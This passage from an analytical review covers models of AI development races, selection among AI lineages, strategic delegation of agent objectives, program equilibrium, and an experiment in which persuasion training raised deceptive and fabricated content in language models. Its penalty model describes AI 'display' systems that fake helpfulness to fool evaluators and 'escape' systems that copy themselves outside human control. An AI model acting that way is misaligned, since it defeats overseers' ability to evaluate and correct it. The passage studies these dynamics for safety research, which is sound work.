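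The model varies what teams know about capability, not objectives. Every team knows from the start what the others want and how much they mind losing, and can work out how careful they will be and how likely a disaster is. The public version therefore comes close to full transparency among the competitors, but in the upper row five races out of twelve still end in disaster. The model leaves out the AI's own goals, so the disaster could result from a hidden goal or an accident.

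The teams could avoid this outcome if they could make a binding agreement. When capabilities are public, the more capable team wins in equilibrium, and it would also win if everyone chose total safety. With *e* = 0.5, both teams would prefer total safety. But if the leader chose it, a close rival could cut its own precautions and win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and efforts to build trust, and note that secrecy hinders trust. Each team chooses only once in the model, so the model can't show how public information might help people reach or enforce such an agreement.

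### Adding luck to the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states race, and a state that is *d* points ahead wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A half-point lead wins 73% of the time when *m* is 2 and 95% of the time when *m* is 6. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the race approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

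States choose more safety when luck matters more, because cutting safety then raises their chance of winning by less. Suppose two states have equal capabilities and know it. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *mδ*/4. This adds *esmδ*/4 to its expected payoff, while the lower safety subtracts *δ*/2. The two effects balance at *s* = 2/(*em*), so each state chooses that safety level, or total safety if it is more than 1. With *e* = 1, both states are totally safe when *m* is 2, but their safety level is only 0.2 when *m* is 10.

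Publicity therefore lowers the risk when states discover they are far apart, because they compete less, and raises it when they discover they are close, because they cut their precautions. Luck weakens the second effect in particular, since a state then gains little from edging ahead of an equal rival. In an example with *e* = 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information riskier than private only when *m* is above about 6, so that small leads usually decide the race. A high *m* isn't sufficient by itself. The race in the lower row of the table involves no luck, but public information is still safer than private there because enmity is low and capabilities vary little.

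Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the losing state's carelessness causes damage, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. Suppose each state contributes half of the overall safety in the example with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. If nobody knows any capability and luck has no effect, the risk rises from zero to 1/2. The increase comes from an externality, which publishing the capabilities would not remove.

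They illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans built missiles quickly and learned in 1961 that they had 40 to the Soviets' 4. On this account publicity would have prevented a race, because the Americans would have seen that the Soviets were behind. But the Americans' earlier mistake can't easily explain why they had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning the truth. The model also gives states no way to bluff, and bluffing was central to the Soviet strategy. They use the space race to show the opposite effect. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to speed up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent.

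Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government began to spend heavily on the project. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which could also explain the spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked their examples to match the theory, so the examples can't count as a test of it.

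AI capabilities may be hard to make public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that attempts to measure its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two countries could publish everything they have and still disagree about who is ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that both states know how decisive the race is, and that neither can stay out of it or choose what to reveal. A government that believes a small lead will decide the race may cut its precautions even if that belief is wrong. They therefore warn that exaggerated claims about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk.

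### Selection among AI systems that fail together

In three related papers from November 2026, the economist Andrew Lo and his co-authors model natural selection of the kind Hendrycks describes. Unlike the race between teams, this process does not require anyone to choose how careful to be.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, illustrate the main idea with a "lineage", a population of AI copies that share the same inherited behaviour. In 80% of generations the environment rewards copies that complete their task, and in the other 20% it rewards copies that follow a rule of conduct. Copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. Always completing the task gives an individual copy its best odds of leaving successors, at 80%. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule, and its chance of lasting ten generations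 is about 11%. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule.

All copies face the same conditions at the same time, so the mixture protects the lineage as a varied portfolio protects an investor. The outcome also depends heavily on what the environment rewards. In a test environment that rewards only task completion, the lineage that ignores the rule grows fastest. In Brennan and colleagues' model, that lineage can spread even if no one misunderstands it.

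*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems that people can help or neglect. In each cycle of training and deployment, an AI copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people or spends everything on making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour "aligned" and the second "self-directed". "Aligned" here means that the system helps people with resources it could have used for its own growth, regardless of what it wants.

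With probability *p*, a failure of shared software or infrastructure hits every copy in a lineage at once. People can then restore a helpful copy with probability *a* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *a*, so *a* measures how accurately they target their help. At *a* = 1 they restore all the helpful copies and no others, and at *a* = 1/2 they restore both kinds equally often. A lineage may also be able to restore itself, and *h* is its capacity to do so divided by the capacity that people provide.

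Helping people slows a lineage down in normal times but protects it after a failure. If people provide nothing except restoration, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful copies is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a* + *h*)/(2*a* − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. With perfect targeting and no ability to restore itself, this is simply *p*/*c*. If a shared failure has a 2% chance of happening in each cycle and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources, selection favours 20% helpful copies.

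### When perfect targeting isn't enough

Even perfect targeting fails once a lineage can do enough for itself. Suppose an entirely self-directed lineage turns a tiny share *f* of its copies into helpful ones. After a failure, the lineage is larger by a fraction *f*/*h*, since human restoration adds to what it would have recovered alone. In normal times it grows more slowly by a fraction *fc*. The change pays only if *p*/*h* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. Selection therefore favours no helpful behaviour at all when

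*h* ≥ *p*/((1 − *p*)*c*).

In the example, this limit is about 0.20. If an AI lineage can recover one fifth as well by itself as with human help, selection does not favour helping people, however well people can tell which systems deserve help. The lineage may still benefit from human help, but not by enough to offset what it loses by earning that help.

Lo and Zhao describe two ways in which a lineage could cross this limit. It could build its own backup capacity, and once that protects it using fewer resources than helping people does, selection switches abruptly from favouring help to favouring backup. Or it could become so numerous that each member receives too little of a fixed amount of human restoration. If the AI population can keep growing without people, this growth eventually eliminates the helpful behaviour even if no technology improves.

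Targeting also has to be quite accurate before it has any effect. With the same numbers and no self-restoration, selection favours helpful behaviour only if *a* is above about 0.855. Accuracy depends partly on knowledge, but Lo and Zhao distinguish the ability to classify a system correctly from the willingness to act on the result. If people classified every system correctly but gave only 80% of their help to the right ones, *a* would be 0.8, and selection would still not favour helpful behaviour.

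If people reward helpful copies in ordinary times, and do so accurately enough for the extra reward to cover the cost *c*, selection favours a lineage that always helps, even if failures are rare. A well-informed customer who pays more for a better service does roughly this, at least when the customer is the one who benefits.

Some helpful behaviour may also not be enough for humanity to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If the effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, at least half of the copies must help. With fewer, such as the 20% in the example, humanity dies out in their model, provided that the AI population can outgrow the human one without human help.

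Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative to see how often the share is sufficient. It was sufficient in only 2.4% of them, even with no self-restoration. Adding a reward worth 20% of a copy's normal output raised this to 36.4%. Relaxing all four main parameter ranges instead raised it to 99.7%, so the results depend heavily on the ranges. Lo and Zhao say these percentages aren't probabilities of anything happening, and they have no data on how often failures of this kind occur.

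### Who pays for evaluation?

Targeting takes work, because someone has to examine what AI systems do and direct help to the right ones. When the systems become more helpful, everyone may benefit, whether or not they contributed. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good.

Lo and Zhao add this to the model by dividing people into those who target their help and those who give it indiscriminately. Both groups suffer equally from self-directed AI. If they also benefit equally from helpful AI, the only difference between them is the effort the first group spends on targeting. That group therefore does worse and shrinks until targeting is too inaccurate to support any helpful behaviour, and everyone loses the benefit.

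Targeting can survive if the people who do it receive enough of the benefit privately, but only if enough people target at the start. In the example with *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and no self-restoration, about 71% of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any helpful behaviour. Below that share, there is no helpful behaviour to benefit from, so even a large private share of the benefit gives those who target nothing.

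Full transparency would make this public-good problem smaller, since nobody would have to spend resources finding out what a system had done. People would still have to act on the information, and Lo and Zhao don't say what share of the resources goes to acting. In their model, people's habits spread through differences in population growth over human generations, whereas a government can tax everyone and set up an evaluation agency within a few years. I think the problem is real, but the model exaggerates how hard it would be to solve.

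### Penalties and evaluation errors

People can also restrict the systems they disapprove of, for example by denying them computing power. In this part of the model there are no shared failures and no rewards. A system that evaluators judge to be self-directed loses a fraction *π* of its copies, and evaluators misjudge a system with probability *ε*. Selection acts on four types:

- **Self-directed** systems ignore people's wishes, and usually pay the penalty.
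- **Compliant** systems really help, at a cost *c*, and occasionally pay the penalty by mistake.
- **Display** systems spend a fraction *c*_D of their resources on looking helpful, and never pay the penalty.
- **Escape** systems spend a fraction *c*_E on copying themselves outside human control, and never pay it either.

Compliance beats self-direction only if the penalty is larger than *c*/(1 − 2*ε* + *cε*). But a heavy penalty also hurts compliant systems that evaluators misjudge, a risk that display and escape systems avoid. Compliance beats both only if the penalty is smaller than (min(*c*_D, *c*_E) − *c*)/(*ε*(1 − *c*)).

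Lo and Zhao give an example in which compliance costs 0.10, display 0.15 and escape 0.20, with an error rate of 0.10. Genuine compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556, and display wins when it is 0.9. Their formulas give the following ranges for other error rates.

| Error rate *ε* | Penalties at which compliance wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.100 |
| 0.05 | above 0.110 |
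| 0.10 | 0.123 to 0.556 |
| 0.20 | 0.161 to 0.278 |
| 0.30 | none |

As the error rate falls to zero, the lower limit falls to the cost of compliance and the upper limit disappears. Once the error rate is below about 0.056, even the maximum penalty of 1 is not too harsh. Better evaluation therefore makes strong enforcement safe in this example.

This depends on display and escape costing more than compliance. If either cost less than 0.10, compliance would lose at every penalty, even with an error rate of zero. An error rate of zero is not full transparency, because *ε* covers only mistakes about the self-directed and compliant types, and a display system fools the evaluators every time. If people could see all conduct, display would stop working. Escape might still work, because a system that runs on computers nobody can switch off doesn't have to fool anyone.

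People also need the power to impose a penalty. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao assume that this power depends on how many people keep the ability to manage without AI. That ability is a disadvantage in normal times and useful only when AI systems fail, so selection among people preserves less of it as failures become rarer. In one example, the maximum penalty is 0.5, compliance lowers an AI system's payoff by 0.2, and independence from AI lowers a person's payoff by 0.3. Even with no evaluation errors, compliance then beats self-direction only if the chance of a serious AI failure in a human generation is above 12%. More reliable AI could therefore leave people able to see exactly what it was doing but too dependent on it to penalise it.

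Removing the penalties later would also remove the reason to comply. If helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per cycle and people help all systems indiscriminately, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its initial value over a human generation of 50 cycles.

### How far to trust the selection models

The third paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), considers AI systems that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation has the wrong target, however accurate it is, trying more variants only brings the systems to the wrong behaviour faster, while their scores improve. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly. Even if everybody knew the target and saw the scores, they would still need to recognise that the target was wrong and be willing to change it.

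The insurance argument for helpful behaviour relies on copies in the same lineage acting independently, so that some help while others don't, but copies of one AI model may well act alike. Lo and Zhao analyse the opposite extreme, where all copies make the same choice in each cycle. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and perfect targeting, the amount of self-restoration that eliminates helpful behaviour falls from about 0.20 to about 0.006, so almost any independence from people would be enough to eliminate it.

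Selection may also take a long time to reach the outcomes these models describe. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao started with mostly helpful AI populations and removed the penalties and rewards. The populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to approach their final mix. Even at three months per cycle, 600 cycles would take 150 years, and people could change the rules many times before then.

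## Models in which rivals can see each other's objectives

In the race models, every team's aims are fixed and every rival knows them. An owner using strategic delegation gives an agent an objective different from their own and lets rivals see it. This may answer Christiano's question about shareholders.

Thomas Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) quotes one of his examples, the "conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation". A government that would rather retreat than fight can hand command to a general who would rather fight. An enemy who knows the general's character has a reason to retreat first. If the enemy didn't know it, the government would gain no such advantage, and the general would start fights it doesn't want.

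Vickers (1985) applied the idea to firms whose managers value output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied managers whose pay depends on a mixture of profit and sales revenue. In their model, owners who care only about profit first choose their managers' contracts. The managers then see one another's contracts and decide how much to produce.

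### An agent that cares about more than profit

Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price minus the unit cost equals 30 minus the firms' total output. If firm B makes *q*_B units, firm A earns *q*_A(30 − *q*_A − *q*_B), which is highest when *q*_A = (30 − *q*_B)/2. So A makes half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from B. If both agents maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100.

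Now A's owner publicly gives its agent a bonus for every unit, on top of profit. B's agent sees this, expects A to flood the market, and cuts its own output to (30 − *q*_A)/2. A's profit is then *q*_A(30 − *q*_A)/2, which is highest at 15 units. A bonus of 7.5 per unit makes the agent choose exactly that. B makes 7.5 units, and A earns 112.5 while B earns 56.25. (The bonus costs A's owner nothing overall, because the owner can lower the agent's fixed salary to match. For a piece of software, it is only a term in the objective.)

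B's owner can do the same. If the rival's agent has a bonus of *t*, an owner earns most when their firm makes (30 − *t*)/2 units. If both agents have a bonus of *t*, each firm makes (30 + *t*)/3 units. The two outputs are equal when *t* is 6, and each firm then makes 12 units and earns 72.

| Who has an aggressive agent | Output of A and B | Price minus cost | Profit of A and B | Consumers' gain |
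|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10, 10 | 10 | 100, 100 | 200 |
| A only | 15, 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5, 56.25 | 253 |
| Both | 12, 12 | 6 | 72, 72 | 288 |

The last column is the difference between the most buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Both owners would prefer the top row to the bottom one. But if only one owner went back to a pure profit objective, that owner would earn 64 instead of 72. Each owner ends up with an agent that everybody knows has a different objective from the owner's own.

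A's owner could instead order the agent to make 15 units, but owners often have to give instructions before they know how strong demand will be, and a bonus lets the agent adjust. Fershtman and Judd's argument relies on this uncertainty. Without it, both owners could order exactly 10 units, and neither would gain from a more aggressive contract, because the other agent would make 10 units regardless.

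Strategic delegation matters mainly in markets with a few large competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it sets no bonus. In the example, the bonus is 6 with two or three firms, about 4.6 with five and about 2.7 with ten. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers become profit maximisers as the number of firms grows without limit.

Ritz found that in 2004 General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all considered market share when setting executive pay, and that Merrill Lynch described its scheme as a way to maximise shareholder value. Ritz calls this evidence suggestive but selective. Boards might also reward market share because they expect it to bring profits later, whether or not the reward affects rivals.

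Rewarding agents for market share leads to less aggressive competition than rewarding them for sales. With market-share contracts, each firm in the example would produce about 11.6 units and earn a profit of about 79. An agent rewarded for market share cuts its output less when a rival expands, so the rival's owner has less reason to make its own agent aggressive.

### Who wins and who loses

This rivalry hurts the owners but benefits their customers. Consumer surplus (the table's last column) rises by 44%, a figure Ritz also gives. The combined total for firms and consumers rises from 400 to 432. An agent whose objective differs from its owner's can therefore do more good than an obedient profit maximiser.

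Whether the aggressive agents make society as a whole worse off depends on what the firms make. Suppose each unit does harm worth *h* to people who neither make nor buy the product. Total output rises from 20 units to 24, so these outsiders lose another 4*h*, while firms and consumers together gain 32. Society as a whole is worse off if *h* is more than 8. If *h* is less than 8, the outsiders still lose, and nobody in the model has a reason to compensate them. The outsiders could read both agents' objectives but could do nothing about them.

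Owners can also do badly with agents that share their objectives exactly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies AI agents that act for several people or organisations. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 3 if it shares it, or 2 if it has the beachfront road to itself and 0 if it shares it. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although they would average 4 if they took different roads.

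Sourbut and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal and perfectly capable. They don't model how principals respond to one another's choice of agent, but Fershtman and Judd do. Together, the two models separate the harm from a distorted objective from the harm caused by agents failing to cooperate.

### Rivals have to see the contract and believe it

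A secret bonus would reduce A's profit. Suppose A's owner adds the bonus of 7.5, but B's agent doesn't know about it and keeps making 10 units. A's agent makes 13.75 units, the price falls, and A earns about 86 instead of 100. The aggressive objective is profitable only because it leads B's agent to produce less, and B's agent won't do that unless it knows about the objective.

Publishing the contract may not be enough, because the rival must also be confident that nobody will change it. Once B has cut its output to 7.5 units, A's owner would gain by quietly cancelling the bonus. A's agent would then make 11.25 units, and A would earn about 127 instead of 112.5. If B's agent suspects this will happen, it has no reason to cut its output.

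Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that a contract cannot commit an agent when rivals can't observe it, provided two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the principal and agent must feel the same way about income and effort. He adds that these conditions typically fail. For example, owners who can't watch a manager closely may write a contract only to motivate the manager or to share risk, but it may also commit the manager against rivals.

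Other economists have debated how accurately rivals must observe each other's moves. According to Ritz's review, Bagwell (1995) showed that even a tiny chance of a rival misreading a move can destroy the value of committing to it, but later work found that this depends on the kind of error. In a laboratory test by Huck and Müller (2000), Bagwell's claim held for inexperienced players when errors were common, but failed for experienced players even when errors were fairly common. Ritz concludes that imperfect observation may be less of a problem than Katz's critique suggests, but that the argument still requires contracts that the parties cannot renegotiate.

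Most explanations of harmful competition become weaker as people learn more, but strategic delegation requires rivals to know an agent's objective. Publishing the objectives of competing AI agents could therefore give their owners a new reason to distort those objectives. Software might suit strategic delegation well if outsiders could verify which version was running, but badly if its owner could quickly replace it.

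Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017), in *Managerial Delegation Theory Revisited*, show that the standard results may fail when managers negotiate their pay with owners. This objection is weaker for AI agents, which normally don't bargain over their objectives.

### When firms compete on price

The distortion reverses direction when firms choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose A and B sell similar but not identical products, at margins of *m*_A and *m*_B over cost. A sells 33 − 2*m*_A + *m*_B units, and B's sales follow the same rule. Two profit-maximising agents each set a margin of 11, sell 22 units and earn 242.

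When agents compete on price, an agent that expects its rival to charge more will charge more itself. Each owner therefore wants an agent that is known to charge high prices, and can get one by making the agent subtract a small penalty from the value of each sale. With a penalty of 1.5 per unit, each agent sets a margin of 12, sells 21 units and earns 252. Both owners gain, and their customers pay more. If the product harmed outsiders, the lower output would slightly reduce that harm. Pricing algorithms could act as agents of this kind.

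Fershtman and Judd draw the general lesson that an owner will distort an agent's objective in whichever direction makes the rival's agent act in the owner's favour. Aggression helps the owner if rivals respond by backing off, and restraint helps if they respond with restraint. It's unclear from the theory which response to expect from companies that compete by removing human supervisors. If they respond like firms that choose quantities, a company might want to be known for an AI that never waits for approval. If they respond more like firms that set prices, it might prefer to be known for caution.

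### Which objectives survive selection?

Owners choose their agents' objectives deliberately in these models, but selection could produce similar distortions without anyone planning them. Economists study this with the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Individuals act on their preferences, but those preferences spread according to a material payoff such as profit. For example, a firm that prioritises growth will pursue it, but its way of doing business will spread only if it makes money.

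In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that when competitors can see one another's preferences, in almost every game and for almost every family of distortions to those preferences, some amount of the distortion benefits the player who has it. Selection therefore won't eliminate it, as long as types with higher payoffs grow faster. For such competitors, this contradicts an older argument that markets should remove every firm that fails to maximise profit, even if no firm tries to maximise it.

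The reason is that a small distortion costs very little but can change a rival's behaviour by a noticeable amount. In the quantity game, a bonus of *t* costs A only *t*²/4 if B does not react. But B does react, and A's profit becomes

100 + 10*t*/3 − 2*t*²/9.

With a bonus of 1, A gains about 3.1, but it would lose 0.25 if B ignored the bonus. For a small enough *t*, the term with *t* always outweighs the one with *t*². The same reasoning applies to a penalty in games where restraint is an advantage, so the theorem covers both generous and spiteful distortions.

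Heifetz and colleagues also show that the benefit extends to principals who hire delegates with preferences that differ from their own. They cannot say whether the distortions that survive benefit anyone outside the game. Their proof assumes that the players see each other's preferences perfectly, although they give one example in which the result holds with imperfect observation.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied selection among all possible preferences over outcomes. They found that when players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which here means that it gives the players the highest payoff they could get if both followed the same strategy. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs.

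The example of the two firms with human supervisors shows why. Each firm earns 3 if both keep supervision and 2 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that firm earns 5 and the other earns 1. In a large population where every firm drops supervision, each earns 2. Suppose a few newcomers arrive that prefer to do whatever their partner does. When paired with established firms, they drop supervision and also earn 2, but when two newcomers meet, they recognise each other, keep supervision and earn 3 each. The newcomers therefore earn slightly more on average, so they spread.

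If the newcomers could not recognise one another, they would have to treat everyone alike. A newcomer that kept supervision would then almost always meet a firm that dropped it, and earn 1, so the population would continue to drop supervision. In this model, supervision can survive only if objectives are visible.

A rare but accurate look at a competitor's objective can do more to destabilise an equilibrium than a constant stream of vague information. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing the other player's preferences clearly could upset an inefficient equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, considers players who instead receive a signal containing almost no information about the opponent. Every strict Nash equilibrium, in which a player who deviates alone does worse, then remains stable, however often the signal arrives.

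### Efficient for whom?

This result seems to contradict strategic delegation, in which visible objectives cut two firms' profits from 100 each to 72 each. The results differ mainly because the models allow different objectives. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners can only give their agents a mix of profit and sales to maximise, which makes an agent more or less aggressive towards every rival. Dekel and colleagues allow any preference over outcomes, including ones that lead players to cooperate with their own kind and compete with others.

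But "efficient" refers only to the players. If the two firms in the quantity game each restricted output to 7.5 units, they would each earn 112.5, the most they could earn while behaving alike. This is the efficient outcome in Dekel and colleagues' result. However, the firms would be acting as a cartel, and consumers' gain would fall from 200 to 112.5. People harmed by the product would be better off, because total output would fall from 20 to 15.

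In the supervision game, the efficient outcome for the firms is also better for outsiders. In the variant where each firm earns 4 when both drop supervision, dropping it is efficient for the firms, and selection on visible objectives would favour it. Outsiders don't take part in the game, so their losses don't affect which objectives spread.

Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, further weaken the link between visibility and efficiency. They change one assumption, letting a player's preferences depend on the other player's type as well as on the outcome. A firm might then treat companies like itself well and all others badly, even when both groups behave the same way.

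When such preferences are available, a population can settle into almost any symmetric outcome that gives players more than their "minmax" payoff, the lowest payoff a rival can hold a player to. In the supervision game the minmax payoff is 2, because a firm whose rival drops supervision can earn 2 by dropping it too.

Suppose that each established firm keeps supervision in a random 1% of its encounters with firms of its own type and always drops it with other firms. The established firms earn about 2.02 on average. Newcomers that prefer to match their partners can no longer invade, because the established firms recognise them and drop supervision, so the newcomers earn no more than 2 from nearly all their encounters. This arrangement is stable even though every firm could earn more. A population that keeps supervision half the time would earn 2.75 and be equally safe from newcomers.

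Herold and Kuzmics conclude that the theory can't predict which outcome will occur when preferences are visible. In the supervision game, it can't even predict whether supervision will be normal or almost absent. The firms only need to recognise that a newcomer isn't one of them, so they don't have to understand every newcomer's preferences.

These models pair players at random, whereas real firms choose whom to deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the approach is incomplete without this choice, because preferences affect who meets whom, which in turn affects which preferences spread. If firms that keep supervision could find one another and refuse to deal with the rest, they would earn 3 each while the others earned 2. But firms that had given up supervision could also choose to trade mainly among themselves, as they do in Critch's production web.

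### Programs that read each other

A delegate can also follow instructions that depend on the other side's instructions. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible orders as a commitment device, and gives salespeople, lawyers and sports agents as examples. Computer programs make the idea more exact, because one program can read another's code before acting.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed games in which each player submits such a program. In the supervision game, both owners might submit this one:

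*If the other program is identical to this one, keep supervision. Otherwise, drop it.*

If both owners submit this program, both firms keep supervision and earn 3. An owner who submits anything else faces a rival that drops supervision, and can earn at most 2. Neither owner gains by changing programs, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The firms reach it in a single round, without court fines or later rounds in which to punish each other.

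Visible code makes this cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both owners submit a program that always drops supervision, each earns 2, and neither can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support a wide range of outcomes, much as Herold and Kuzmics later found for visible preferences. These outcomes include collusion. In the quantity game, two programs could each make 7.5 units if the other was identical and flood the market if it wasn't.

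The program that the rival reads must also be the one that runs. An owner who could swap it afterwards would be tempted to, like the owner who wants to cancel a bonus.

Comparing programs letter by letter is a crude test, because a program with one extra space would fail it even if it behaved identically. A better program might keep supervision whenever the other would too, but this can become circular, because each program's decision then depends on the other's. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* questions the common intuition that players who can see each other's strategies will cooperate on these terms.

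Herold and Kuzmics show how players' preferences can lead to a contradiction when they depend on each other. Suppose one player is happy exactly when the other is unhappy, and the other is happy exactly when the first is happy. The first player is then happy exactly when he is unhappy. Herold and Kuzmics avoid this by letting preferences depend on the other player's predefined type, and Tennenholtz's program avoids it by comparing text.

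Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, study programs that reason about each other's behaviour. One program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. In the supervision game, this program would keep supervision only if it could prove that the other firm would too.

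Two copies of this program both keep supervision, provided they can search for long enough, even though they might seem likely to wait for each other and then both drop it. If there were a proof that both keep supervision, each program would find it and keep supervision. Anyone who reads the code can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof that both keep supervision therefore exists, and the programs find it.

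This program never keeps supervision while its rival drops it, as long as its proofs are sound. It also treats any program it can't prove anything about as an opponent, so competition could reward owners for submitting programs that are easy to understand. Nobody can yet prove such things about a large neural network, which rules out most modern AI systems. However, language models can read each other's programs and act on what they find without a proof.

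Critch and colleagues also consider a more trusting program, which keeps supervision unless it can prove that the other firm will drop it. If both firms run this program, both drop supervision. A proof that both drop it would lead each program to find the proof and drop it, so Löb's theorem applies again. The firms' owners could have read every line of both programs and still expected both to keep supervision, because the programs seem to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

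## Experiments with language models in competition

Theorists can specify what every competitor in a formal model knows, but researchers who make language models compete have to build that knowledge into the experiment. So far, they have mostly made only some information visible.

### Training a model to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win customers, votes and likes, then checked whether the models' messages had become more harmful. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to a source text, such as the product description. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for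 testing.

A third model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with short biographies. Each member read two messages based on the same source, commented on both and picked one. El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

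Training usually made the models more persuasive. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama won 56.3% of its sales contests against its untrained version, where 50% would be a tie. Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests after text feedback, but barely more than half of its sales contests with either method.

El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for harm in the test messages. In sales, it looked for practices that American consumer law might treat as unfair or deceptive. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone although silicone was not in the description. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back". For disinformation, it flagged any number missing from the source, so even raising a death toll from 78 to 80 counted.

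The table gives the share of messages with each kind of harm, with the relative change in brackets.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
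| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
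| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The relative changes can make small effects look large. A 57.1% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation means about 15 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 9, which could easily be chance, and it came with almost no gain in sales. Qwen's social media posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's social media posts contained fewer invented numbers after training, even though they won more likes.

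The figures in the abstract combine results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. El and Zou repeat these figures in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

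### How solid are the results?

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city or the countryside. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again rose for both models under both methods. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

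The repeat also suggests how noisy the measurements are. Untrained Llama's rate of social media disinformation was 7.78% in the first set of tests and 5.86% in the second, even though an audience cannot affect a model before training. That gap is nearly as large as the fall El and Zou measured after training Llama.

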